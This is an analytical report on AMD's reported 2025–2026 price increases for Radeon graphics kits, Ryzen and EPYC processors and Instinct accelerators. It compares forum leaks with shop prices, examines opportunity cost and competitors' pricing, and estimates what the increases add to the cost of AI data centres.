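In June, TweakTown's *AMD plans to increase the price of its graphics cards by 10-15%* (2026) reported that the rise was planned for the second half of the year. On 1 July, Khan (2026), in *AMD Tells ASUS, XFX, And Sapphire To Brace For 10% Costlier Radeon*, reported that AMD had notified its board partners of a 10% rise in kit prices that month. By 1 August, HotHardware was covering what looked like a new notice, which TweakTown said was for a rise of at least 10% starting in August. Board Channels was the source for all of these reports.

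The July and August reports probably describe one increase. TweakTown linked the August notice to a plan that AMD had settled on in July but delayed, and treated the increase as part of the 10–15% rise planned for the second half of the year. Two separate 10% increases would total 21%, well above that range. 吕 (2026) explained in *RX 9000系列Q3全面涨价 涨幅比首发最高50%* that AMD had waited because demand for graphics cards was only just recovering, sellers still had stock to clear, and AMD didn't want to raise prices before Nvidia did.

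This doesn't quite fit the July post, which named partners that had already received a notice. AMD may have told them about the increase in July without saying when they had to start paying it. In that case, Board Channels had the size about right but the date a month too early. Partners may instead have paid 10% more in July and then another 10% in August. Hardware Unboxed's July prices can't settle the question, because few, if any, cards built from the more expensive kits would have reached shops by then.

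### The reports of the autumn

On 9 September, a week before the Board Channels post about AMD's whole range, Kinghorn (2026) warned of higher graphics card prices in China in *Both Nvidia's RTX 50-series cards and AMD's RX 90-series cards may go*. In October, Board Channels reported that AMD had raised its suggested prices in China for the fourth quarter. SecurityDog (2026) summarised the changes in a post on a German website, *AMD soll Radeon-Preise für das vierte Quartal anheben*, and noted that AMD had not confirmed any worldwide increase.

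On 13 October TweakPC's *AMD und Qualcomm ziehen nach Intel an der CPU-Preisschraube* reported that AMD was about to raise Ryzen and EPYC processor prices by around 10% because TSMC had raised its prices by about 10%. The September post gave the same increase and reason, so this may be a repeat of that report with processors added.

At the end of October, Board Channels expected AMD to raise kit prices again in November. InternetUA said this could be the second increase in two months and that its size was unknown. But according to the same forum post, in the translation Funk used, AMD changes its prices once a quarter. Either AMD was departing from that schedule, or the October and November increases were part of the same quarterly review.

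| Date of report | Products | Reported increase | Origin | Shop prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | All graphics cards, from early 2026 | At least 10% | UDN | RX 9070 XT up 7% by February |
| December 2025 | Graphics kits | $10 per 8 GB | Industry source | Rose, but not in line with memory |
| December 2025 | Ryzen 9000 and older processors | Varied by model | Industry sources | No immediate change |
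| February 2026 | Radeon cards | 5–10% since the new year | Board Channels | About right, then flat until July |
| Spring 2026 | PC and server processors | 5–10% and 10–20% | Commercial Times | Little sign for PC processors |
| July 2026 | Graphics kits | 10% | Board Channels | No rise by the July survey |
| August 2026 | Graphics kits | At least 10% | Board Channels | Radeon cards up 11% in a month |
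| September 2026 | Accelerators, graphics chips and chipsets | About 10% | Board Channels | Radeon cards rose; the rest unknown |
| October 2026 | Suggested prices of Radeon cards in China | Up to 700 yuan | Board Channels | Radeon cards up 12–17% in ten other countries |
| October 2026 | Ryzen and EPYC processors | About 10% | Supply-chain reports | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Graphics kits, from November | Unknown | Board Channels | Unknown |

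### Why the reports can't simply be added up

Four of these reports, from November 2025 and from July, August and September 2026, gave an increase of about 10%. Four separate increases of 10% would raise a price by 46%, because each one applies to a price that the earlier ones have already raised:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.46

If the July and August reports describe the same increase, there were only three increases, totaling 33%. A kit that cost $300 at the start would then cost $399, rather than the $439 it would cost after four.

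One price increase can produce several headlines, because AMD plans it, tells its partners, gives them a starting date and issues new suggested prices before shops charge more. Someone who missed the earlier steps may mistake a later one for a new increase. The summer increase went through all of these steps between June and August.

The September notice, the October suggested prices and the November kit increase could likewise all be part of one increase from AMD's price review for the fourth quarter. A separate 10% increase every month from July to November would raise prices by 61% in total, while one 10% increase in the summer and another in the autumn would raise them by 21%.

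### What changed in China in October

SecurityDog gave the October changes in yuan, but not the old prices. In August, Notebookcheck's *AMD Radeon RX 9000 graphics cards could reportedly get a major price* had published two prices for each card, also from Board Channels: a suggested online price for the third quarter, and a lower one labelled MSRP, which usually means manufacturer's suggested retail price. The October changes almost certainly apply to the higher price, because applying them to the lower one would put the RX 9070 at 5,899 yuan, more than the faster RX 9070 XT at 5,599.

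The launch prices in this table come from 吕, and all prices are in yuan:

| Card | Memory | Launch price | Third quarter | October change | Change in % | New price compared with launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | 4,999 | 6,999 | 0 | 0% | +40% |
| RX 9070 | 16 GB | 4,499 | 5,599 | +700 | 12.5% | +40% |
| RX 9070 GRE | 12 GB | 4,199 | 4,599 | +400 | 8.7% | +19% |
| RX 9060 XT | 16 GB | 2,899 | 4,299 | +600 | 14.0% | +69% |
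| RX 9060 XT | 8 GB | 2,499 | 3,099 | +300 | 9.7% | +36% |
| RX 7650 GRE | 8 GB | 2,049 | 2,499 | +400 | 16.0% | +41% |

The six percentages average 10%. Including the old RX 6500 XT, whose price also stayed the same, lowers the average to just under 9%.

AMD may have kept the RX 9070 XT's price unchanged in October because it had already risen more than the RX 9070's. The table shows that in August the XT's suggested price was 40% above its launch price, compared with 24% for the RX 9070. The October increase brought the RX 9070 up to 40% as well. The two cards use the same chip and the same amount of memory, so AMD seems to have been restoring the usual price gap between them.

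The two versions of the RX 9060 XT differ mainly in their memory. In October, the price of the 16 GB version rose by 600 yuan (about $90), exactly twice the increase for the 8 GB version, which suggests that memory was the main reason. However, 16 GB of GDDR6 had become only $10–12 more expensive in the third quarter, so the increase must also have covered older costs or higher margins.

Since launch, the price gap between the two versions has grown from 400 to 1,500 yuan, an increase of about $165. Margins can account for a lot of that increase. At spot prices, the extra 8 GB of memory cost about $45 more in September 2026 than in July 2025. If AMD keeps a 50% gross margin and companies further down the supply chain add another 50% to the price, that $45 becomes $135 in the shop, before the sales tax that Chinese shop prices include.

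Sellers don't always follow the suggested prices. When the August list came out, VideoCardz found Radeon cards on the Chinese retailer JD.com priced both above and below it. Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT and RX 7650 GRE Crash Below MSRP* relayed a Chinese account that shops were selling both cards at a loss because demand had collapsed, with the RX 9070 XT at about 4,950 yuan and the RX 7650 GRE at 2,150.

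The Chinese price of 6,999 yuan for an RX 9070 XT, about $1,050, may be the source of the August price of more than $1,000 in the Polish magazine PC Format. Hardware Unboxed found the card for $750 in the United States that month. If PC Format did use the Chinese price, American shop prices rose much less over the summer than its figure suggests.

### What shops charged elsewhere

Between July and August, Radeon prices in the ten countries Hardware Unboxed covered rose by 11% on average, and the prices of all graphics cards rose by 15%. Overall prices then rose by 7% in September and 10% in October, for a total increase of 35% in three months, which TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported on 2 November. In October alone, the 16 GB RX 9060 XT rose by 17%, and the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT by 12% each, according to 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026).

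The RX 9070 XT's price rose by an average of 7% from November 2025 to February 2026, 8% from February to August, and 12% in October. These increases compound to about 29%. If the card's price also rose by 7% in September, like the overall market, the total increase was about 38% in eleven months.

German prices can be followed by model. The figures for July and August are Hardware Unboxed's minimums, and the October ranges are from the magazine PC Games Hardware, as SecurityDog relayed them:

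| Card | July | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 XT | €650 | €730 | €816–930 |
| RX 9070 | €580 | €630 | €670–761 |
| RX 9060 XT, 16 GB | €410 | €435 | €546–659 |
| RX 9070 GRE | – | – | €580–678 |

From the August price to the lowest October price, the RX 9070 XT rose 12%, the RX 9070 6% and the 16 GB RX 9060 XT 26%. These figures may overstate the increases, because the magazine may not have looked for the cheapest card. PC Games Hardware noted that German street prices were mostly still below the new suggested prices, although they had been above the original ones for some time.

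Hardware Unboxed's October prices are too early to show the effect of a November increase, so it is still unclear whether that increase reached shops.

### Why higher shop prices don't prove that wafers were the cause

Between July and August, the lowest price for an RX 9070 XT rose by 24% in Brazil and 4% in Canada but did not rise in the Philippines. The 8 GB RX 9060 XT rose by 40% in India and stayed at $360 in the United States. AMD's wafers cost the same wherever the card is sold, so differences this large within a month must come mostly from local conditions, such as exchange rates, competition between shops and how much old stock they have.

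Old stock also affects which cards' prices rise first. TechSpot suggested that the 16 GB RX 9060 XT had risen gradually because it sold well and shops kept restocking it with more expensive units. The less popular 8 GB version stayed cheap for longer, then rose by 16% in August, twice as much as the 16 GB version. A jump in one month can therefore reflect costs that AMD's partners paid much earlier.

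The survey's method can also exaggerate a change. Suppose three shops sell a card for $700, $760 and $780. If the first shop runs out, the lowest price rises by almost 9%, although no shop has changed its price. This is most likely when cards are scarce or buyers rush to avoid an expected increase.

Some shops seem to have raised prices before AMD did. Mujtaba reported a price jump in China on 26 July, but AMD's summer increase probably didn't start until August.

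Prices in October are even harder to attribute to AMD's costs. The RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT both rose by 12% in the ten countries, although AMD had reportedly raised the suggested price of only one of them in China. AMD might have charged partners more for both kits. But prices rose across the whole market that month, including for cards AMD doesn't make. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went from $6,890 to $9,400 in the United States. That $2,510 increase is more than a tenth of the price of a wafer, which holds dozens of such chips, so wafer prices can have caused only a tiny part of it.

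To isolate the effect of TSMC's prices, a researcher would need to know AMD's price for the same kit and the cost of the memory in it, both before and after the change. Comparing chips from TSMC with similar ones from another foundry would also help. Shop prices don't allow either comparison.

### How good was the forecast?

Board Channels expected the increase in the fourth quarter, and the October changes to suggested prices fit that prediction. It was an easy prediction, though, if AMD reviews its kit prices every quarter.

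The size of the increase is harder to judge because the actual change in the kit price in October is not public. China's suggested card prices rose by about 10% on average, the same number as in the forecast, but the forecast was about what AMD charges its partners. In the example of a $600 card with a $200 kit, a 10% rise in the kit price adds only 3–5% to the price of the card. An average rise of 10% on finished cards would therefore suggest that kit prices rose by more than 10%, or that partners and shops took higher margins.

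The October prices came from Board Channels, as did the September post, so they don't independently confirm it. Hardware Unboxed's survey is independent, but it shows only that Radeon cards became more expensive, which they would probably have done anyway.

Judging by its earlier reports, the Board Channels forum seems fairly reliable on whether AMD is planning to raise kit prices, but less reliable on the amount and the date. It was right about the general direction of Radeon prices in December 2025 and in the summer of 2026. However, it seems to have given twice the true amount in December and to have been a month early in July. In February it predicted further increases soon, but shop prices stayed flat or fell until the summer.

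This record is almost entirely about graphics cards, but the September post covered much more. AMD negotiates accelerator prices privately, so a 10% increase could have taken effect without outsiders noticing. Chipset prices are also confidential, and a change would be hard to detect from motherboard prices. If a $200 motherboard contains a $40 chipset, a 10% increase in the chipset's price adds $4, which is less than many shops' weekly discounts.

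Ryzen processors were not on the forum's list. TweakPC expected their prices to rise too, but gave no shop prices and noted that AMD had not announced anything. The increases reported in December and in the spring had barely affected shop prices at first, so even a real increase in October might not have reached shops until the end of the year.

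## Why could AMD charge more while sales to gamers fell?

Sales to gamers had become a small part of AMD's business by the autumn of 2026, and its largest customers wanted more chips than it could supply. In the third quarter, which ended on 26 September, AMD's revenue rose 45% to a record $13.4 billion. Data-centre products brought in $8.5 billion of that, 97% more than a year earlier. PC and gaming products brought in $3.7 billion, down 8%. Gaming revenue alone fell 40% to $773 million, less than 6% of the total.

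AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, while Intel expected $15–16 billion. Dina (2026) pointed out in *AMD earnings* that this would be the first time AMD outsold Intel.

The third-quarter results show that AMD depended little on the customers most likely to object to higher prices. The quarter ended before the price rise reported in September was due to start, so the results can't show its effect.

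### What happened to sales of consoles, cards and PCs

Most of the fall in gaming revenue came from chips for consoles and for handhelds such as the Steam Deck. On the earnings call of 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, mainly blamed lower sales of these chips and called the decline normal for this stage of a console's life, according to the translated record in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) instead blames AI data centres for buying up memory, which made consoles and PCs more expensive.

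Both explanations are plausible, but the 40% fall also looks worse than it is because the year before was unusually good. Gaming revenue rose 181% to $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to AMD's results as reposted by Hartware. Even after the fall, gaming revenue was about two thirds higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

Radeon cards did better than the total suggests. AMD's revenue from gaming graphics was lower than a year earlier, but Su said sales of Radeon cards to final buyers grew from the second quarter to the third, when shop prices were rising. Some people probably bought early to avoid the next increase. If AMD measures these sales in dollars, higher prices could also explain some of the growth.

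PC processors brought in $2.9 billion, 7% more than a year earlier, mainly because of strong sales of laptop chips. But Su said PC sales had slowed late in the quarter as memory and other components became more expensive. AMD was planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

Falling demand usually pushes prices down because unsold chips pile up and sellers discount them. AMD was trying to prevent a surplus by shipping fewer chips. Kovar reported that Su told analysts the company was "aligning sell-in with sell-through". Sell-in is what AMD ships to distributors and PC manufacturers, and sell-through is what final customers buy, so keeping the two equal stops unsold chips from building up.

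AMD was also concentrating on buyers who care less about price. Su had earlier said the company was focusing on businesses and the expensive end of the PC market, according to TechRadar. Eastmoney's summary of the November call describes AMD as avoiding price wars over cheap PCs. A bank that needs new laptops for its staff is less likely than a student building a gaming PC to put off the purchase over an extra $20.

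### Why server processors ran short

AI accelerators had been scarce for years, but by the summer of 2026 a shortage of ordinary server processors was limiting server shipments. One cause was the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses other software.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a program. The model, running on an accelerator, writes a change to the code. A server processor then runs the program to test the change, and the model's next step depends on the result. Server processors also do the work when an agent searches a database or opens a web page. A chatbot answering a single question needs little of this work, but an agent may repeat the cycle hundreds of times. Millions of agents working at once therefore need a large number of server processors.

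Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on graphics chips. That is misleading, because the large language models behind agents still generally run on accelerators. Su said agents were increasing demand for both kinds of chip, and that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's Muse agent in its first six weeks.

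Accelerators also create demand for processors, because a server full of accelerators needs a host processor to feed them data and coordinate their work. OpenAI chose AMD's current EPYC generation, code-named Turin, as the host for the first accelerators it designed itself. AMD can therefore sell processors even to a customer that is building an alternative to AMD's Instinct chips.

On its November 2025 earnings call, AMD (2025) reported that customers were planning much larger purchases of processors because of AI. A year's notice was too short to build a new chip factory, which takes several years. AMD also kept underestimating the demand. In August 2026 it expected revenue from server processors to grow more than 70% in 2027, and by November it expected that revenue to double.

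Intel's difficulties made the shortage worse. Wheatley reported that Intel's shares fell more than 30% in a day at the end of October, after a weak forecast and doubts that it could meet demand. Intel's and AMD's server processors run the same software, so a cloud company that can't get enough from Intel can switch to AMD fairly easily. Some of Intel's unfilled orders would then go to AMD.

Accounts of the November call differ on whether AMD was short of supply. Wheatley contrasts AMD with Intel and quotes Su as saying that AMD had secured the wafers, packaging, memory and other parts it needed. Eastmoney's summary says management admitted that demand exceeded supply. Both can be true if AMD had secured enough parts for the growth it forecast but not enough to meet all the demand. Kovar's account fits this reading, since it says that when an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply,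 Su replied that AMD was working with its suppliers to increase supply.

### Opportunity cost

The server shortage can affect the price of a gaming chip even if the chip costs no more to make. When AMD uses a scarce wafer for graphics chips, it gives up the profit it could have made on server processors. Economists call this lost profit an opportunity cost, and a company that ignores it may use its wafers for less profitable products.

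By the earlier estimate, a 4-nanometre wafer yields about 114 good dies for the RX 9070 XT or 854 good processor dies. Suppose a server processor uses eight of the processor dies, and AMD has $1,000 left from each sale after paying for everything except the wafer. The wafer makes 106 processors and brings in $106,000. For the graphics chips to bring in as much, each would have to leave AMD with:

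$106,000 ÷ 114 = $930

That is more than most shops outside China charged for the whole card. The $1,000 is an assumption, but even at $250 per server processor, AMD would have to make more than $230 on each graphics chip.

AMD still makes graphics chips, so something besides wafers must also limit its server sales. If wafers were the only limit, AMD would fill every server order before making any graphics chips. A server processor also needs a large substrate, the circuit board that carries the dies, and the customer needs memory and electricity for the finished server. AMD may also accept lower profits from gamers for a while because customers and game developers who leave for Nvidia could be hard to win back.

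A 10% price rise would barely narrow a gap this large. Opportunity cost better explains why AMD didn't cut prices when demand from gamers weakened. At lower prices, AMD would have sold more cards and needed more wafers to make them.

AMD's accounts also show this difference in profitability, but less precisely. According to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026), the data-centre segment earned operating income of $2.88 billion, about 34% of its revenue, while client and gaming earned $573 million, or 15%. Engineering and sales costs have already been deducted from these figures, so they don't measure the profit from a wafer.

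### Which chips compete for the same wafers?

The argument only works for products that need the same scarce resource. AMD's current products use these TSMC processes for their main dies:

| Process | PC and gaming products | Data-centre products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | EPYC Venice, Instinct MI450 series |
| 3 nm | – | EPYC Turin with compact cores, Instinct MI350 series |
| 4 nm | Radeon RX 9000, Ryzen 9000 | EPYC Turin with standard cores |
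| 6 and 7 nm | Console chips, Radeon RX 7650 GRE, older Ryzens | Supporting dies in EPYC Turin and Instinct MI350 |

Radeon RX 9000 cards and Ryzen 9000 processors overlap in manufacturing with the standard version of Turin. Ryzen 9000 and this version of Turin use nearly the same small processor die, so AMD can easily move production from one to the other. Cloud companies were still buying Turin in large numbers in the third quarter, so the argument is strongest for desktop processors and reasonable for graphics cards.

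The argument that gaming chips compete for scarce wafers is much weaker for AI accelerators. AMD makes none of its current gaming chips at 3 nanometres or below, where TSMC's customers reported the worst shortage. Gaming chips therefore don't take 2- or 3-nanometre wafers away from AMD's Instinct accelerators, and they don't use the advanced packaging that accelerators need. Motherboard chipsets use even older processes, so scarce server wafers can't explain a higher price for them.

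As customers move from Turin to Venice in 2027, AMD should need fewer 4-nanometre wafers for servers and could use more of them for Radeon cards. TechSpot expects a new generation of Ryzen processors that year. If those use the same 2-nanometre process as Venice, AMD will have to divide its scarcest wafers between desktop processors and server chips.

### Why one company's increase makes the next one easier

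AMD's main competitors were also raising prices. Intel planned to charge about 10% more for PC processors from 5 October 2026, its third increase since late 2025. TweakPC reported on 13 October that Qualcomm, which designs phone chips and some laptop processors, was following Intel too. Nvidia was charging more for its data-centre AI systems.

A company that raises its price alone loses customers to its competitors, but fewer leave if a competitor has already raised its price. Suppose AMD and Intel each sell a processor for $300 that costs $150 to make, and AMD sells 100 of them. AMD loses two sales for every $3 it adds to its price and gains one for every $2 Intel adds.

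| Intel's price | AMD's price | AMD's sales | AMD's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | 100 | $15,000 |
| $300 | $330 | 80 | $14,400 |
| $330 | $300 | 115 | $17,250 |
| $330 | $310 | 108 | $17,333 |
| $330 | $330 | 95 | $17,100 |

If AMD raises its price from $300 to $330 before Intel does, its profit falls by 4%. If Intel has already moved to $330, the same increase lowers AMD's profit by less than 1% compared with staying at $300. AMD's most profitable price is then about $311, so it benefits from following Intel part of the way even though its own costs haven't changed.

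A shortage makes a larger increase worthwhile. If AMD can make only 95 processors, its best response is to match Intel's $330, because at any lower price it would have more customers than processors. An increase by Intel and a limited supply of wafers can therefore together justify a 10% rise that neither would justify alone.

The companies don't need to talk to each other to do this. Competition law generally forbids agreements on prices, but it lets a company consider a competitor's price when setting its own. News reports make this easier. DigiTimes had published Intel's plan about a week before the Board Channels post, so AMD could expect Intel's processors to become more expensive before its own reported increase took effect. AMD seems to have been just as careful with graphics cards in the summer, when it reportedly waited because it didn't want to raise prices before Nvidia.

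The companies may also have been responding to the same costs, since Qualcomm, like AMD, buys wafers from TSMC. Similar price increases within a few weeks are therefore poor evidence that one company was following another.

### Cost recovery or scarcity pricing?

AMD may have raised prices because its chips cost more to make (cost recovery) or because customers wanted more chips than it could supply (scarcity pricing). The reason probably differs by product.

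The results for client and gaming fit cost recovery better. Operating income fell by $294 million from the year before and revenue by roughly $320 million, so AMD's costs there barely went down although it sold less. The segment's operating margin dropped from about 21% to 15%, which would be surprising if AMD were using the shortage to make more money from gamers. However, the segment includes consoles, and engineering costs don't shrink when sales do, so the figures don't show whether AMD earned more or less on each Radeon chip.

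AMD's data-centre operating margin rose from 25% to 34%. Higher prices could explain this, but so could selling more chips at the old prices. AMD earned about 43 cents of additional operating income for every additional dollar of data-centre revenue. Its company-wide gross margin is 56%, excluding items such as stock compensation. If data-centre chips earn a similar margin, each additional dollar of sales at the old prices would have brought in about 56 cents before operating expenses, enough to account for the 43 cents.

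AMD's overall gross margin gives little support for a large increase in profit per chip. On the same adjusted basis, it was 54% in the third quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2025), 57% in the fourth (AMD, 2026), and 56% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. AMD forecast about 55% for the fourth quarter of 2026, when the reported price rise was due.

A 10% price rise on everything AMD sells would have lifted its margin from 56% to 60% if costs had stayed the same. The margin would have fallen to 55% only if the average cost of the same products had also risen by 12.5%. A price rise on only PC and gaming products would add just under one percentage point to the margin, and other changes could easily hide that.

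One such change is in the mix of products. AMD expected to earn more from AI accelerators than from server processors for the first time in the fourth quarter. Eastmoney lists the rising cost of the memory in accelerators as a pressure on profits. The margin can therefore fall even while AMD earns more on each chip. In *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems*, Hsiao (2026) writes that AMD's next test is whether it can keep its margins during this expansion.

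AMD's inventory suggests that any increase meant to cover TSMC's 2027 prices came early. The inventory had reached $11.5 billion, mostly in preparation for data-centre sales. AMD's fourth-quarter forecast implies that the goods it sells that quarter will cost it about $7.7 billion, so it held enough for roughly four and a half months. Much of what AMD sells early in 2027 will therefore come from wafers it bought at 2026 prices. However, the inventory also includes memory that AMD may have bought at very high prices.

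Opportunity cost makes the two explanations hard to separate. If AMD charges gamers more because it could have used the wafers for server chips, the increase counts as profit in its accounts, even though it covers what economists consider a real cost. A price raised for this reason should fall once TSMC has enough capacity, even if wafers stay expensive.

Comparing AMD's price and cost for the same chip before and after the increase would best show whether AMD was recovering higher costs or charging more because chips were scarce. AMD publishes neither figure, and it reports operating income but not gross margin for each segment. The number of chips sold would also help, because customers normally buy less when higher costs push up a price, while stronger demand can raise both the price and the number sold. Server chips seem to fit the demand explanation, since AMD expected both unit sales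 and average prices to grow, although the average also depends on the mix of models.

Waiting times can also help explain the price rise. If cloud companies still have to wait months for EPYC processors at the new price, AMD could have charged even more, and scarcity probably matters more than cost. If distributors have plenty of Ryzen processors and Radeon cards at the new price, a shortage of those chips can't be the reason for the rise, and higher costs or Intel's and Nvidia's price increases are more likely explanations.

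## What does the rise mean for the cost of AI computing?

If every buyer of AMD's AI accelerators paid the reported 10% more, a new data centre built around them might cost about 6% more. But the largest buyers have their own agreements with AMD, so a notice to trade partners may not change what they pay.

### How AMD sells accelerators

The largest agreements give their size in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Three of AMD's agreements also give the customer something besides chips:

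| Customer | Announced | Size | What AMD adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | Up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | An investment of up to $5 billion |

A warrant is the right to buy shares at a set price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, OpenAI earns its first shares once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of MI450 accelerators, and the last share-price target is $600. Any shares it hasn't earned by October 2030 are cancelled. AMD ties Meta's warrant to deliveries in a similar way.

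Anthropic's agreement with AMD is worth tens of billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 卜 in *AMD拿下Anthropic数百亿美元芯片大单，另将投资50亿美元获股权*. AMD pays its investment in Anthropic in stages as Anthropic deploys the chips, and was also discussing whether to guarantee the rent on some of Anthropic's future data centres. 卜 says AMD offers such incentives because it is weaker in software, as AI companies are more familiar with the programs that run Nvidia's chips.

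AMD delivers many of these accelerators in its Helios racks. Kovar reported that by early November, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running, and that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro were about to ship them too. Because a rack also contains processors and networking chips, a 10% rise on the accelerators alone would add less than 10% to the rack's cost.

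Customers have to order long in advance. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that a gigawatt of computing takes 12 to 24 months of planning. Customers were planning to install roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators in 2027, and Su told analysts that AMD already knew which data centres would receive them. According to AMD (2026), this includes Anthropic's first gigawatt, with installation starting in the first half of 2027.

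### Would the notice change these contracts?

According to 中华网's account, the September post was about the prices AMD quotes to partner customers. Quotes are offers for new orders, but OpenAI already has a purchase agreement, so AMD could charge it more for the same chips only if that agreement allows it.

It is not public whether the rise affects what OpenAI pays AMD. AMD's filing on their agreement describes the warrant in detail but gives no price for a chip or a rack. The agreement could fix the price, link it to the cost of memory, or leave it open for later deliveries. The price of the later gigawatts is probably less settled than that of the first, because OpenAI made a binding commitment only to the first. The filing also specifies MI450 chips only for the first gigawatt, so the rest can use other Instinct accelerators, including models that AMD may not have priced yet.

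Eastmoney reported that more expensive high-bandwidth memory was putting pressure on AMD's profits. This could mean that AMD's contracts don't let it pass on the whole increase, but, as with wafers, its percentage margin would fall even if customers paid exactly the extra cost.

Smaller buyers are more likely to pay the 10% increase. A university that wants a few servers has no agreement with AMD and pays what the server maker asks. The server maker may well buy accelerators at quoted prices. 李 expected server makers to face higher prices for accelerators and processors at the same time, which would make it harder for them to absorb either increase.

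### Discounts paid in shares

Fortune (2026) valued Meta's agreement at up to $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. A 10% price rise on all of it would cost Meta up to $10 billion more.

At AMD's share price of 21 September 2026, the 160 million shares in Meta's warrant would be worth $97 billion, almost as much as the whole purchase. That day's jump in the share price added $7.7 billion to the value of a full warrant. Changes in AMD's share price can therefore matter about as much to Meta as a 10% change in the price of the chips.

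AMD probably didn't intend to give back nearly the whole price. The final target of $600 in OpenAI's warrant suggests the shares were worth much less when AMD agreed to these terms. Meta also has to buy all six gigawatts and meet further conditions to receive every share. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller part of the company.

The warrants also give customers a reason to keep buying after a price rise. Suppose Meta has taken five gigawatts and the price of the sixth rises by 10%. Meta would save about $1.7 billion by refusing the increase, but might lose shares worth several times that. If the contracts leave the price of later deliveries open, AMD can raise it by more than a buyer's size would suggest.

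AMD emphasises adjusted profit margins to investors. According to Eastmoney, its adjusted results exclude changes in the value of customers' warrants, which affect its profit under standard accounting rules. A stable adjusted margin therefore doesn't show that the net price of accelerators was stable.

### What Nvidia's customers were told

There is better evidence of a price rise on systems with Nvidia's accelerators. Ford and King (2026) reported for Bloomberg on 22 August, in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, that servers containing these chips would in many cases rise in price by more than 15% because of the soaring cost of memory. The increase applies to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with the flagship Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The companies that build servers for cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle had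 recently notified their customers.

Ford and King's sources were anonymous, and Nvidia didn't respond to their questions. But the article specifies who sent the notices, what kind of customer received them and when the new prices start. The increase also varies with the generation of chip and the amount of memory, as one would expect if memory is the cause. The September post about AMD gave a single figure for products with and without memory.

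The 15% increase is in the price of a complete server, so it doesn't show how much more Nvidia charges for its own chips. Servers also contain ordinary memory, and some of the increase may cover what server builders pay for it.

Ford and King took the increase as a sign that even Nvidia could not hold its prices or absorb the higher costs. Nvidia probably could have absorbed much of them. At its gross margin of 75%, a product that sells for 100 costs 25 to make. If that cost rose by 15%, to 28.75, Nvidia could keep the price at 100 and still have a 71% margin. A price rise of 15 would match the extra cost only if the cost had risen by 60%. That is possible when memory is the largest part of an accelerator's component cost and its price is rising steeply. But Nvidia also had little reason to absorb anything while customers wanted more chips than it could supply.

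Nvidia's price increase makes it easier for AMD to charge more for accelerators, and Intel's does the same for processors. According to Ford and King, whether competitors benefit will probably depend on how much memory they can get.

### What 10% adds to a data centre

Suppose accelerators make up 60% of the cost of a data centre, and the rest goes on the building, power equipment, cooling, networking and other servers. If accelerators become 10% more expensive, the total cost rises by 60% of 10%, or 6%. A fixed budget then buys 1/1.06, or 94.3%, of what was planned. This is like losing $5.7 billion from a $100 billion budget.

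The 60% is an assumption, and the true share depends on the site and on what the budget includes:

| Accelerators' share of cost | Rise in their price | Rise in total cost | Less computing for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 4% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 15% | 9% | 8.3% |

These figures apply only if every accelerator in the data centre becomes more expensive. If a cloud company gets a tenth of its accelerators from AMD, and only AMD raises its prices, the company's total cost goes up by 0.6%.

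TrendForce expected the large cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2027. If data centres cost 6% more, the larger budgets would buy about 42% more computing instead of 50% more, so the price rise would slow the companies' expansion only a little.

While accelerators are scarce, a higher price may not reduce the total amount of computing that buyers get. TSMC and the memory manufacturers can supply only so many parts, and AMD can sell every accelerator it makes from them. If AMD charges 10% more, the same number of chips goes into data centres, and AMD or its suppliers keep more of the money. Buyers with fixed budgets get fewer chips, and buyers with more money get the rest. The higher price would reduce the total only once supply had caught up with demand, or if it discouraged customers from ordering chips for later years.

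### The falling cost of AI performance

While chips were getting more expensive, the cost of getting a given result from AI fell. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

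At 13-fold a year, the trend makes up for a 6% cost increase in about eight days:

365 × ln(1.06)/ln(13) = 8.3

The exact pace of the decline makes little difference to this conclusion. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Those rates would offset a 6% increase in five days and two weeks, respectively. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of correct answers fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Even the slower of these rates would offset the increase in under three weeks.

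After eight days, the cost of the result is back to where it was before the price rise, but it would have been about 6% lower if accelerators had stayed at the old price. That difference remains for as long as accelerators cost more.

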